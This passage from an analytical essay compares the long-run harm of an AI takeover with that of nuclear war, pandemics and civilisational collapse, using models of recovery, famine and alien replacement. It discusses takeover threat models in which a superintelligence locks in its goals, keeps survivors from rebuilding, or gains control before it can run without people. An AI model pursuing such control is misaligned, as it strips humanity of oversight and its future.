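To compare these outcomes, Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who acts on behalf of humanity. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year for ever. With an aligned AI in charge, it might grow by 30 per cent. The planner discounts at 3 per cent and gives extinction a value of zero. How much risk she accepts depends on how much people gain from being extremely rich:

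| How wellbeing rises with consumption | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Without limit (logarithmic) | about 45% | 42 years after takeover |
| Up to a ceiling | about 1 in 100,000 | 379 years after takeover |

Growiec and Prettner think the second row is more realistic, but it depends heavily on how well off people are at the start. Their results imply that consumption begins at about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value in the model. Given the ceiling they place on wellbeing, people already have 99.998 per cent of the maximum, so any amount of extra wealth would add almost nothing. Someone who thought ordinary lives today fell far short of the best possible would accept a larger gamble.

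The case for reducing the risk doesn't depend on the ceiling. Even if wellbeing rises only with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction from an otherwise prosperous future. Without relying on an astronomical number of future people, Growiec and Prettner conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety.

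The model can't show whether AI is a worse way to go extinct than war or disease, because it gives no value to anything an AI does after the last human dies. It treats nuclear war and pandemics as a constant extra risk, which simply raises the discount rate. The results therefore hold only if AI doesn't change that risk. AI might lower it by designing vaccines or enforcing disarmament, or raise it by designing diseases or making nuclear escalation easier.

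Discounting makes a survivable war count for more relative to extinction. If every year would otherwise be equally good, a war that made the next fifty years worthless and then allowed a full recovery would destroy 78 per cent as much value as extinction at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. At 0.2 per cent the figure would be about 10 per cent, and with no discounting and a billion years ahead it would be almost zero.

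## Whether humanity would recover from nuclear war and other catastrophes

Unless we discount the future heavily, the harm done by a nuclear war depends mainly on *q*, the chance that humanity recovers. If nobody else would use the universe and an AI-run future would be worth nothing, a takeover destroys 1/(1 − *q*) times as much value as the war. That is ten times as much if *q* is 0.9, as in the earlier examples, 100 times if it is 0.99, and twice if it is 0.5.

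We can estimate *q* by multiplying the chance that anyone survives, the chance that the survivors rebuild an advanced civilisation, and the value of that civilisation's future as a fraction of the one we lost. If these are 0.99, 0.9 and 0.9, *q* is about 0.8. This makes *q* the expected share of the lost future's value that is recovered instead of a probability, but it lets us include cases where survivors rebuild something worse than what they had.

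### How many people a nuclear war would kill

Most deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger. Burning cities would send up soot, and if it reached the stratosphere, above the weather, it would stay there for years and block sunlight. Crops would then fail even in countries that no bomb had hit.

In 2022, a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how many people would starve after nuclear wars of six different sizes. They simulated the climate after each war and used it to predict harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat and catches of wild fish. They then calculated how many calories each country would have once its stored food ran out. The table shows their estimates if countries stop trading food and people eat half the grain that now goes to livestock.

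| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Warheads used | Killed by the bombs | Without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, with larger bombs in the later ones. The last row describes a war in which bombs hit the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany, and harvests fall by about 90 per cent within three or four years. The figures are based on the 2010 population of the countries studied, 6.7 billion, so this war would leave about a billion survivors, roughly the population of the world in the early nineteenth century. Parfit's war, which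 kills 99 per cent of people, would leave fewer than a tenth as many.

Even in the largest war, some countries could feed themselves. Australia relies heavily on wheat, and in the model its wheat harvest shrinks little or even grows. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries, though the modellers think refugees would probably arrive in both. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, finds that no place is resilient to all of them but that Australia is resilient to the widest range. It adds that even Australia would need continued international trade and cooperation.

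The death toll also depends on how people respond. If they ate all the crops now fed to livestock, stopped wasting food at home and shared it equally across the world, everyone could survive the war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot. Without those measures, 2.5 billion people would starve. Factories could also make protein from natural gas, and *Methane Single Cell Protein* estimates that they could meet the world's protein needs within 2.5 to 4.5 years, but most of the people counted in the table's last column would be dead by then.

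### The dispute over smoke

Whether a burning city would cause famine on other continents depends on how high its smoke rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove soot within days or weeks. The modellers cite recent forest fires in Canada and Australia as evidence that smoke can climb higher. Sunlight heated the smoke from those fires and lifted it into the stratosphere, where it stayed for many months. But the largest of these fires put only about 20,000 tonnes of soot there, and even the smallest war in the table produces 250 times as much. We also can't infer from forest fires how much soot a burning modern city would produce.

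Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, says scientists are divided over the effects. The US Congress asked for an independent review, which became the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review committee did no climate modelling of its own, so the report offers no new estimate of deaths. It lists unknowns, including how much material in a modern city would burn, whether rubble burns like standing buildings, how high the smoke would rise and how much soot rain would remove.

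The committee also thinks many earlier studies assumed too many warheads. Some had each side using its whole arsenal, whereas about half is more likely. The committee's example of a large war involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in the last row of the table. The committee also wants future studies to include a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets. Bombs that fell outside cities would probably cause less soot. But halving the number of warheads might not halve the soot, since 500 warheads in the table produce nearly a third as much soot as 4,400. They also leave almost half as many people without food.

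The number of deaths is therefore very uncertain. If hardly any soot reached the stratosphere, the largest war might kill closer to 360 million people than 5 billion, not counting deaths from the breakdown of transport, hospitals and trade. Estimates by Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied nuclear war and the collapse of civilisation, imply 630 million expected deaths from wars between the United States and Russia before 2050, after allowing for the chance that no such war happens. One critic's estimate is about 2 per cent of that. But *q* depends less on the number of dead than on whether enough people survive to rebuild, and hundreds of millions would survive under any of these estimates.

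### Whether a catastrophe could kill everyone

Killing the last survivors would be much harder than killing most people. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, led a study of whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that his team looked at nuclear war, disease and manipulation of the climate. The study is also relevant to disasters without AI, because a war is less likely to kill everyone if nobody intends it to.

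The team concluded that nuclear weapons would most likely not kill everyone. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland. A nuclear winter would probably also leave survivors.

The team did consider pandemics a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks the species could eventually recover from a few thousand survivors. An engineered disease might come closer to killing everyone, but communities that isolated themselves would be hard to infect. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles, but a far more extreme manipulation of the climate could in principle leave none. Vermeer stresses that none of the extinction scenarios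 could happen by accident and that each would be immensely difficult to carry out.

Another review, *Extinction of the human species*, finds it unclear how plausible nuclear war and pandemics are as causes of extinction. On this evidence, it seems reasonable to put the chance that somebody would survive a nuclear war at 0.99 or higher. We can be less sure that anybody would survive an engineered pandemic, but any survivors would have undamaged buildings, libraries and machines, which survivors of a nuclear war might not have.

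### What survivors would need to rebuild

Rodriguez thinks a collapse of civilisation is unlikely to lead directly to extinction. She describes survivors of an extreme catastrophe struggling to survive for years or decades before they settle into a stable way of life. They might then farm for centuries without ever returning to industry.

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) discusses several reasons why survivors of a catastrophe might not rebuild industrial civilization. Fuels and ores might be too depleted, as Bostrom worries. The climate might become less stable than it has been for the past 10,000 years, the period in which people developed farming and cities. The survivors might also lose technical knowledge for good. If the collapse lasted long enough, an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could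 kill a population too poor to protect itself.

Survivors would also have a larger supply of refined metal than the first industrial societies had. They could take iron from bridges and cars instead of mining and smelting it. For this reason, Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested informally that rebuilding might be as easy as building was the first time, or easier.

A sceptic replies that scrap metal doesn't last. Much of the metal we have refined might corrode into scattered particles within about 500 years, and repeated recycling would lose most of the rest within a couple of centuries of industrial use. Scrap would therefore help most if survivors rebuilt quickly and only once. Over a much longer gap, forests would regrow and much of the carbon dioxide we have added to the air would disappear, so people rebuilding after 10,000 years could have more timber and a better climate than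 people rebuilding after 500, but hardly any usable scrap.

### A model of repeated collapse

The sceptic, who takes a longtermist view, has built a simple model in which losing a civilisation can be almost as bad as extinction. In this model, humanity entered Sagan's time of perils in 1945, when it first had weapons that could destroy its civilisation, and will leave it when people can live securely on other worlds. If the chance of collapse is *r* each year and this period lasts *N* years, the chance of getting through it without a collapse is (1 − *r*)ᴺ.

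After a collapse, the survivors' descendants would eventually enter a dangerous period of their own. The model assumes that this period would last longer than ours, because poorer fuels and ores would slow their progress. It multiplies the length by a factor *f*, called friction.

Suppose our own dangerous period lasts from 1945 to 2100, or 155 years. We have survived about 80 years of it and have 75 to go. Our descendants after a collapse would have to survive 155*f* years. If we allow them one attempt, dividing their chance of success by ours gives:

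*q* = (1 − *r*)¹⁵⁵ᶠ ÷ (1 − *r*)⁷⁵

With a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent, we have about an 80 per cent chance of reaching safety. If friction is 4, our descendants must survive 620 years to reach safety, and they have about a 16 per cent chance of doing so. *q* is then 0.19, so the collapse destroys about four fifths as much value as extinction would. The table gives *q* for other assumptions.

| Yearly risk of collapse | *f* = 1 | *f* = 1.4 | *f* = 4 | *f* = 16 |
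|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| 0.3% | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.19 | almost 0 |
| 1.6% | 0.28 | 0.10 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Even without any friction (*f* = 1), a collapse is harmful because our descendants would have to repeat the eighty dangerous years we have already survived. The top row is closer to the view of a critic who thinks catastrophes large enough to end civilisation are extremely unlikely. If the risk is that low, survivors would probably reach safety on their second attempt, even if it took much longer.

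Humanity might get more than two attempts, but the extra attempts matter only if friction is low. Suppose that every collapse left survivors who could try again, and that the yearly risk was 0.3 per cent. If the dangerous period grew by a factor of 1.4 each time, *q* would rise from 0.65 to 0.87, because several attempts would have a fair chance of success. If it grew by a factor of 4, *q* would stay at 0.19, because the third attempt would involve almost 2,500 years of danger and would almost certainly fail.

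One reader of the model questioned whether scarcity would prolong the dangerous years. It might instead slow the return to our present technology, and people with only pre-industrial technology could not destroy civilisation with nuclear weapons. If a shortage of coal delayed the next industrial revolution by 2,000 years but had little effect after that, *q* would hardly change. Judging by Ord's figures, very little value would be lost from the shrinking of the reachable universe over that time.

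The model's author answered that progress beyond our present level could be harder too. People might spend thousands of years knowing how to make dangerous weapons but lacking the metals and energy to settle other planets. They could also be so poor that a single space launch would use up a large part of a nation's wealth. We don't know which kind of delay would be longer, and the model's conclusion about nuclear war reverses depending on the answer.

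### Whether the rebuilt civilisation would do as well

A civilisation could regain its technology but still have a worse future than ours. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that the trauma of a catastrophe might make later disasters, such as a global totalitarian state, more likely. It might also leave people with worse values, which advanced AI could make permanent. But they add that a collapse of industry would greatly delay such AI, so the bad values might fade before anyone built it.

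People whose ancestors had nearly wiped themselves out might also be more careful with dangerous technology. A society that had to grow without cheap fossil fuels might learn to manage its resources better than ours does. These hopes are guesses, as is the fear that catastrophe would make people crueller.

If we have no reason to think the survivors' descendants would be worse than us, we could set the relative value of their future at 1. But when recovery is likely, allowing for even slightly worse values greatly increases the expected loss. If there is a 95 per cent chance that survivors rebuild, lowering the value of their future from 1 to 0.9 reduces *q* from 0.95 to about 0.86 and nearly triples the expected loss from the war, from 5 per cent of the future's value to 14.5 per cent.

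### Meeting AI for a second time

If the survivors' descendants regained our technology, they would still have to deal with advanced AI, so a nuclear war may only postpone an AI takeover.

Suppose that an AI takeover would make the future worthless, and that humanity would have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover if there were no war. If the chance after a war would be only 60 per cent, *q* falls by a quarter. If it would be 90 per cent, *q* rises by an eighth, and the war does less long-run damage than it would in a world without AI.

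A nuclear war could make the survivors more or less likely to build AI safely. The surviving nations might trust each other less and race to build powerful AI before their enemies did, and they might be too poor to spend much on making it safe. But people who remembered the war could be more willing to stop such a race, and a slower recovery could give them longer to study the problem. A war that left industry largely intact might delay AI by only a few years, with the same rivals in charge and too little time for anyone's outlook to change much.

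The war might also have little effect on how AI turns out, because aligning a superintelligence could be easy for any competent society or hopeless for all of them. In either case, how we handle AI would be strong evidence of how our successors would handle it.

For people who consider a takeover nearly certain, this has the uncomfortable implication that a nuclear war could raise the expected value of the future. If humanity has a 10 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover on its present course and would have a 40 per cent chance after a war and a full recovery, the war quadruples that expected value. This calculation doesn't justify a war, because it treats billions of deaths as negligible beside the long-run future and relies on a guess about how people centuries from now would handle AI.

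### Where each disaster can still be stopped

Defences against an AI takeover fail at a different stage from defences against war and disease. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting, *response* keeps it from reaching a global scale, and *resilience* keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone.

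| | Prevention | Response | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Deterrence and arms control | Stopping the war before it escalates | Countries that can feed themselves, and stores of tools and knowledge |
| Engineered pandemic | Controls on dangerous research | Early detection, quarantine and vaccines | Communities that can isolate themselves |
| AI takeover | Aligning superintelligence or not building it | Shutting down a rogue AI before it gains control | Little that a hostile superintelligence couldn't overcome |

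According to the reference entry *Defense in depth*, if the chances of a disaster getting past each layer of defence multiply, halving any one of those chances halves the total risk. Suppose a disaster has a 10 per cent chance of starting, a 20 per cent chance of then becoming global and a 1 per cent chance of then killing everyone. The risk of extinction is 0.02 per cent, and halving any of the three figures reduces it to 0.01 per cent. Without any resilience, the last figure would be 100 per cent and the risk of extinction would be 2 per cent.

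In a nuclear war, resilience may well be the strongest layer of defence. Researchers who modelled the resulting famine assume that each war lasts a week, and they warn that escalation may be very hard to limit once fighting starts. But after the war, survivors could plant crops, have children and make mistakes for several generations without an enemy trying to stop them.

After a takeover, a superintelligence could prevent the survivors from rebuilding, and if it had locked in its goals, it would have a reason to. It might only have to keep them away from advanced computers, and wouldn't need to kill them. So *q* is close to zero even if nearly everyone survives.

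RAND's finding that extinction would be hard to bring about is less reassuring about AI than about nuclear war. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to reduce such risks, made this objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and that was enough to make the country surrender. Once an AI had taken control, it could kill everyone by any means and over any length of time.

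One reader of the reply thought it changed the question, because RAND had asked only whether AI had the means to cause extinction. That is a fair description of the study's scope, but the scope leaves out how hard it would be for an AI to gain control.

According to Vermeer's team, an AI could cause extinction only if it could keep operating without human support, because it would need to act further after society had begun to collapse. An AI that seized control before it could run power stations and make computer chips by itself would still depend on human workers. It could break down along with the economy, leaving survivors free to rebuild, much as they might after a war.

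Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people might deliberately shut down the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI. Suppose this caused a collapse with a 90 per cent chance of recovery, and that an AI-run future would be worth nothing. On the total view, the shutdown would be justified despite the terrible harm if it was certain to work and the chance of a takeover was otherwise more than 10 per cent. On a person-affecting view, the resulting mass starvation could easily make it the worse choice.

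### Comparing lesser catastrophes with AI

Denkenberger and colleagues compared preparing for a worldwide loss of electricity and industry with research on AI safety. Solar storms, cyber attacks, nuclear war or a severe pandemic could cause such a loss. Modern farming relies on industry for fertiliser and transport, and the world stores only a few months of food, so mass starvation could follow. The proposed preparations include a backup radio network and plans for farming and transport without fuel.

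*Long-term cost-effectiveness* estimates how much preparing for a loss of industry and working on AI safety would each improve the long-term future per dollar. The calculation was run many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. One version drew partly on a poll of people at an effective altruism conference, and the other used figures from one of the paper's researchers. The table shows the probability, under each version, that the next dollar would be better spent on preparing for a loss of industry than on AI safety.

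| Source of the figures | With spending at its level at the time | After $30 million of spending on preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Partly a conference poll | More than 99% | About 88% |
| One of the researchers | About 99% | About 50% |

These percentages don't mean that a loss of industry would be worse than an AI takeover, because cheap work that hardly anyone has begun can be a better use of the next dollar even if it addresses a smaller loss. For example, if $30 million spent on preparation saved 0.01 per cent of the future's value and $3 billion spent on AI safety saved 0.1 per cent, the AI work would save ten times as much value but cost a hundred times as much. Preparation would therefore save ten times as much value per dollar.

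Denkenberger belongs to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which has an interest in the result. He and his colleagues accept that errors in their models or theory would probably lower the confidence figures. The preference for preparation remained when they set the four to seven most important variables to pessimistic values at once. But the comparison dates from 2021, and both spending on AI safety and the likely date of advanced AI have changed since.

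According to one critic, figures in another paper by Denkenberger, from 2022, imply that a 10 per cent fall in food production would reduce the value of the future by 12 per cent (a *q* of 0.88). The smallest war in the famine table would cause a fall of roughly that size and kill about 4 per cent of the world's people through bombs and hunger. The critic expects the long-term effect of such a fall to be negligible.

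A loss of 12 per cent seems high for a disaster that most countries would survive with their industry intact. The longtermist who modelled repeated collapse gives the example of a depression that delays progress by ten years. If the risk of collapse is 0.2 per cent a year, the delay adds about 2 percentage points to the total risk. If a collapse would reduce humanity's long-term chances by a fifth, the depression reduces them by about 0.4 per cent. To cause a 12 per cent loss by raising the risk of collapse, a food crisis would have to do something much worse than delay progress, such as cause a larger war.

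### Evidence that would narrow *q*

The National Academies want research groups to run the same war scenarios through different climate models to see which results depend on the model. They also call for better maps of what would burn in cities and for measurements of smoke from real fires. According to Exchange Monitor, the committee wants to shift attention from extreme cases to the "realm of possible outcomes". This work could change the estimated death toll by billions. It would probably change *q* less, because the chance of complete extinction in a nuclear war already looks low.

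Experiments could test whether survivors could feed themselves without industry. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* examines how quickly people could make enough hand tools and equipment for working animals, whether they would have seeds, and whether wood could fuel their machines. Farmers and engineers could try much of this now in one district. If the district could keep farming without electricity or imported fuel, we would have more reason to expect cities and trade to return after a war.

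Estimates of friction could change *q* the most. With a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent and one further attempt, lowering friction from 4 to 1.4 raises *q* from 0.19 to 0.65 and more than halves the loss from a collapse. Engineers could study how much energy it takes to recover metals from old buildings, how far a society could industrialise without coal, and at what stage shortages would slow it down most. Shortages would be much less dangerous if they came mainly before people could build nuclear weapons or engineer diseases.

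It will be harder to find out whether a rebuilt civilisation would have a future as good as ours. Historians can examine how famines, plagues and wars changed the way societies governed themselves and treated outsiders. But those societies recovered while others still had working farms, trade and knowledge, and none had to decide what to do about superintelligent AI.

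## Whether others would use the universe if humanity did not

If a nuclear war or a pandemic killed everyone, the loss would be 1 − *ra*, where *r* is how much of our share of the universe others would use and *a* is how well they would use it. A takeover by an AI that expands into space would leave them none of that share.

### The chance that we are alone

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues "Where are they?", meaning alien civilisations. Our galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one should produce many civilisations, yet we see none. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the share of habitable planets on which life begins, and how long a detectable civilisation lasts.

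*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor in an estimate of how many civilisations exist. In its toy example, the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. If we use the middle value, 0.1, for all nine, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

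The real uncertainty is far wider. Sandberg and colleagues think estimates of how often life begins are uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude. Given that we see no aliens, they put the chance that we are alone at between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe.

The figures for the observable universe matter more for *r*, even though humanity could reach only a small part of it. Aliens who set out before us could travel further than we can, so our replacements might start well outside our reach. The Drake equation also leaves out civilisations that don't exist yet, and one that appeared in a billion years could still settle many of the galaxies we left empty.

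### Why humanity looks early

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from when humanity appeared instead of from the chemistry of life. It assumes that evolution must pass several *hard steps* to produce a civilisation, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet completes *n* hard steps within time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth has a million times Earth's chance.

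Earth's history gives a rough idea of *n*. On a planet that completes every hard step despite the odds, the steps tend to be spread evenly over the available time, with a similar gap left at the end. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain for complex life. That gap suggests about four hard steps, but life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as a cautious middle value.

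Small red stars can shine for trillions of years, and the universe is 13.8 billion years old. If their planets can support advanced life, nearly all civilisations should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of civilisations would appear after ours, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

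"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" argues that humanity appeared early in the universe's history because species like ours can't evolve later. Some civilisations, which the paper calls "grabby", expand, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent species like ours from arising there. Once they have filled the universe, no new species can evolve, so any species that sees no sign of them must have evolved early. Grabby civilisations must also spread fast, because we would probably have noticed slow ones long before they reached us.

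On this model, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and if we expanded we would meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The higher figure is 0.15 per cent of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as within our reach. Humanity would therefore have far fewer galaxies to lose, and if it died out its neighbours would probably use nearly all of them, so *r* would be close to 1.

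The model relies on expansion being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions this assumption, because machines might spread without changing a galaxy's appearance much. If so, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is nearby, and some of the galaxies we hope to settle might already be occupied.

### Why the two approaches disagree

Sandberg and colleagues draw no special conclusion from the fact that we exist or from when we appeared. Hanson and colleagues treat humanity as a typical example of a civilisation that might become grabby, and look for a universe in which our appearing when we did would be unsurprising. This leads them to expect other civilisations to exist, even though they know no more than anyone else about how life begins.

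Tristan Cook's 2022 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, also considers an explanation for our date besides a deadline, which is that planets around long-lived stars may be unable to support advanced life. Most civilisations would then appear around stars like the Sun, before too many of those stars had died, so we wouldn't be especially early. Reasoning as if we were a random sample of people in civilisations like ours, Cook becomes about 85 per cent confident that no grabby civilisation will ever share our part of the universe.

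Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation works only if advanced life must develop much as it did on Earth. Life on ocean worlds, for example, would avoid most of the dangers that supposedly make planets around red stars uninhabitable. Cook accepts that anyone who is certain such planets can support advanced life should expect grabby aliens.

Cook also suspects a mistake in Hanson and colleagues' reasoning. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but show that we are early by comparing us with civilisations on all planets, including very long-lived ones. If we use the wider comparison throughout, our early arrival is evidence that there are few hard steps or few long-lived habitable planets. In either case, our arrival is less surprising, so there is less need to invoke aliens to explain it.

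### How much of our share others would take

*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) estimates *r* directly and treats our existence as a reason to act as if life is common. It illustrates the argument by supposing that civilisations appear around one star in 10¹⁰, one in 10²⁰ or one in 10³⁰. The observable universe has about 10²² stars, so at one in 10¹⁰ it would contain about a trillion civilisations, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us by now.

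We could see no sign of other civilisations at either of the lower rates, one in 10²⁰ or one in 10³⁰. But a large enough universe would contain exact copies of our civilisation, and there would be ten billion times as many at the higher of these two rates. Finnveden argues that our choices therefore matter ten billion times as much if that rate is correct, since our copies will decide whatever we decide. We should therefore act as if it is correct, and expect about a hundred civilisations in the observable universe.

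Finnveden's full calculation covers a wide range of rates at which Earth-like planets might produce civilisations that settle other galaxies. He estimates that such civilisations on about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets could have reached us by now. Since none did, it is very unlikely that more than one such planet in 10¹⁵ produces one. He weights each remaining rate by the number of copies of us that would exist at that rate, then simulates civilisations that appear at random and spread at 80 per cent of the speed of light.

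On average, probes from Earth are the first to arrive in 5 per cent of the region they can reach. If humanity never sent any, others would eventually settle 64 per cent of that territory, so *r* is 0.64. When Finnveden changes his assumptions about travel speeds and the history of planet formation, *r* varies from about 0.5 to 0.8.

Carl Shulman, who commented on the essay, was less sure of the numbers. He thought that much or most of the value at stake might lie in scenarios where we hardly overlap with aliens. Finnveden answered that he had little confidence in his exact rate of civilisations, but still expected *r* to be between 0.3 and 0.95 if travel between galaxies is possible.

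*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (Riché, 2025) splits the argument for replacement into two hypotheses. The first, about *r*, is that others would claim most of the resources whether or not humanity did. The second, about *a*, is that they would produce about as much value per unit of resources as humanity would. Later in the series, Riché adopts Finnveden's 0.64 as a conservative estimate of *r* and uses Cook's simulations for a best guess of 0.84. Both figures depend on evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, Riché finds the first hypothesis mostly false.

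### Why decision theory changes the answer

Under *causal decision theory*, you should choose the act that would cause the best results, while under *evidential decision theory*, you should choose the act you would be happiest to learn you had chosen. The right act is usually the same under both theories, but it can differ when other people's choices match yours.

Suppose an exact copy of you lives in a galaxy so distant that no signal can ever pass between you. If you give money to prevent a pandemic, your copy does the same on its own planet. On causal decision theory you should ignore your copy's gift, because you can't affect it, but on evidential decision theory you should count both gifts, because your giving is evidence that your copy gives too. Cook cites an estimate that the nearest such copy is about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away.

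A simple example shows how this changes *r*. Imagine two equally likely universes:

- In the empty universe, humanity would settle the whole reachable region, and nobody would replace it.
- In the crowded universe, humanity would settle only 5 per cent of the region, and others would take four fifths of that if humanity died out.

On causal decision theory, we have twenty times as much to lose in the empty universe as in the crowded one, so the empty universe dominates the average. If the whole region is worth 1 unit, we have 1 unit to lose in the empty universe and 0.05 in the crowded one. Others would replace 0.04 of that 1.05 total, so *r* is about 0.04. If the crowded universe contains a thousand times as many copies of us, then on evidential decision theory the stakes there are 50 units, of which others would replace 40. The stakes in the empty universe are still 1 unit, so *r* is 40/51,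 or about 0.78. The probabilities of the two universes are the same in both calculations, and only the number of choices we count has changed.

Someone who accepts causal decision theory can still reach the higher figure through the *self-indication assumption*, which says you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who might have existed. Your existence is then evidence that there are many people like you. This makes the crowded universe a thousand times more probable, which has the same effect on *r* as counting the copies' choices. Philosophers don't agree on this assumption either.

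Riché thinks that even someone unsure between the two decision theories should act mostly on the evidential one, because vastly more is at stake under it. But this argument requires comparing stakes across rival theories, which is as difficult here as it was for theories of value. It could also lead someone to act almost entirely on a theory they think is probably wrong. Cook finds that someone who accepts evidential decision theory but cares about average rather than total wellbeing should act as if humanity will probably have no neighbours, because humanity's actions make less difference to the average in a crowded universe.

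### Another species on Earth

Riché notes that Earth probably has one to two billion habitable years left, and that a later species could evolve, build a civilisation and spread into space. This possibility doesn't depend on how common aliens are or on which decision theory is right. In a 2023 exchange that Riché quotes, MacAskill wrote that one could reasonably give a 90 per cent chance that another technologically capable species would evolve, and a 90 per cent chance that aliens would settle the same star systems as us. Ord replied that he thought it more likely that we are alone in the region we can affect.

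Whether human-level intelligence would evolve again depends partly on how hard the final step to it was. If a pandemic killed only humans, simple life, complex cells and animals would not have to evolve again. If the remaining step takes 300 million years on average, the chance of it happening again within a billion years is about 96 per cent. If it takes 10 billion years on average, the chance is about 10 per cent. Riché points to a possible trend towards greater intelligence in evolution, but we know of only one species on Earth that has built a technological civilisation.

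A new species would lose little by starting late, because the reachable region shrinks so slowly, but it could destroy itself before leaving Earth. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a later species settles space, and aliens would otherwise replace 4 per cent of our share, then *r* is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.04, or about 0.33, ignoring the delay. So *r* need not be close to zero, even on causal decision theory and in a nearly empty universe.

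Whether another species on Earth could take humanity's place would depend on the cause of extinction. A virus that infected only people would leave apes, elephants and crows unharmed, whereas a severe nuclear winter might also kill many large animals. An AI that took over Earth could prevent any new species from arising.

### Whether others would do as well as we would

Riché speculates that other civilisations would produce 95 to 99 per cent as much value per unit of resources as humanity, which would make *a* at least 0.95. One main argument for a figure this high is that we know so little about the long-run effects of starting from humans instead of another species that the expected values may be almost the same. The other is that only a few kinds of species may be able to build a civilisation that spreads through space, so those that do may resemble us.

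We may know nothing about aliens' values, but we know something about human aims, and many of us believe that love, friendship and freedom from pain matter. Someone who knew equally little about our own future, and had no reason to favour human aims, might expect human and alien futures to be equally good. But if a good future requires values in a narrow range and humans start near it, a species chosen at random will usually do worse. For example, if humans have a 20 per cent chance of getting the important values right, aliens have a 2 per cent chance, and everything else is worthless, *a* is 0.1.

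There is only weak evidence about what other species might be like. Brian Tomasik, whom Riché quotes, thinks humans are unusually compassionate, so a random replacement species would probably be less so. He allows that a species like the bonobo might be kinder than us, but one like the chimpanzee or the killer whale might be much crueller. Simon Knutsson suggested to him that any species able to settle space would have to cooperate instead of fighting endlessly. Tomasik answered that a species could also keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through loyalty to a group that cared nothing for outsiders.

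Humans may not set a high standard for others to meet. Anthony DiGiovanni, another writer in the collection of quotations, cites genocide and the growth of factory farming as reasons to doubt that they do. He adds that no argument on this question is likely to be robust, since humanity is our only example of a species that might settle space.

Aliens may also lose control of their own AI. Soares expects far more value from aliens than from misaligned AI, but still guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with AI. Their AIs would then be among those using the universe in our place. If those AIs produced nothing of value and the other two thirds of civilisations did as well as a humanity that kept control of its AI, *a* would be about 0.67. Riché gets higher figures partly by comparing aliens with a human civilisation that faces the same danger.

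An *a* of 0.95 therefore seems too high for a comparison with a future that humans control. But a reader who is very unsure what is valuable, or who thinks humans will probably waste most of their future, has less reason to expect aliens to do worse than humans.

### How replacement changes the ranking

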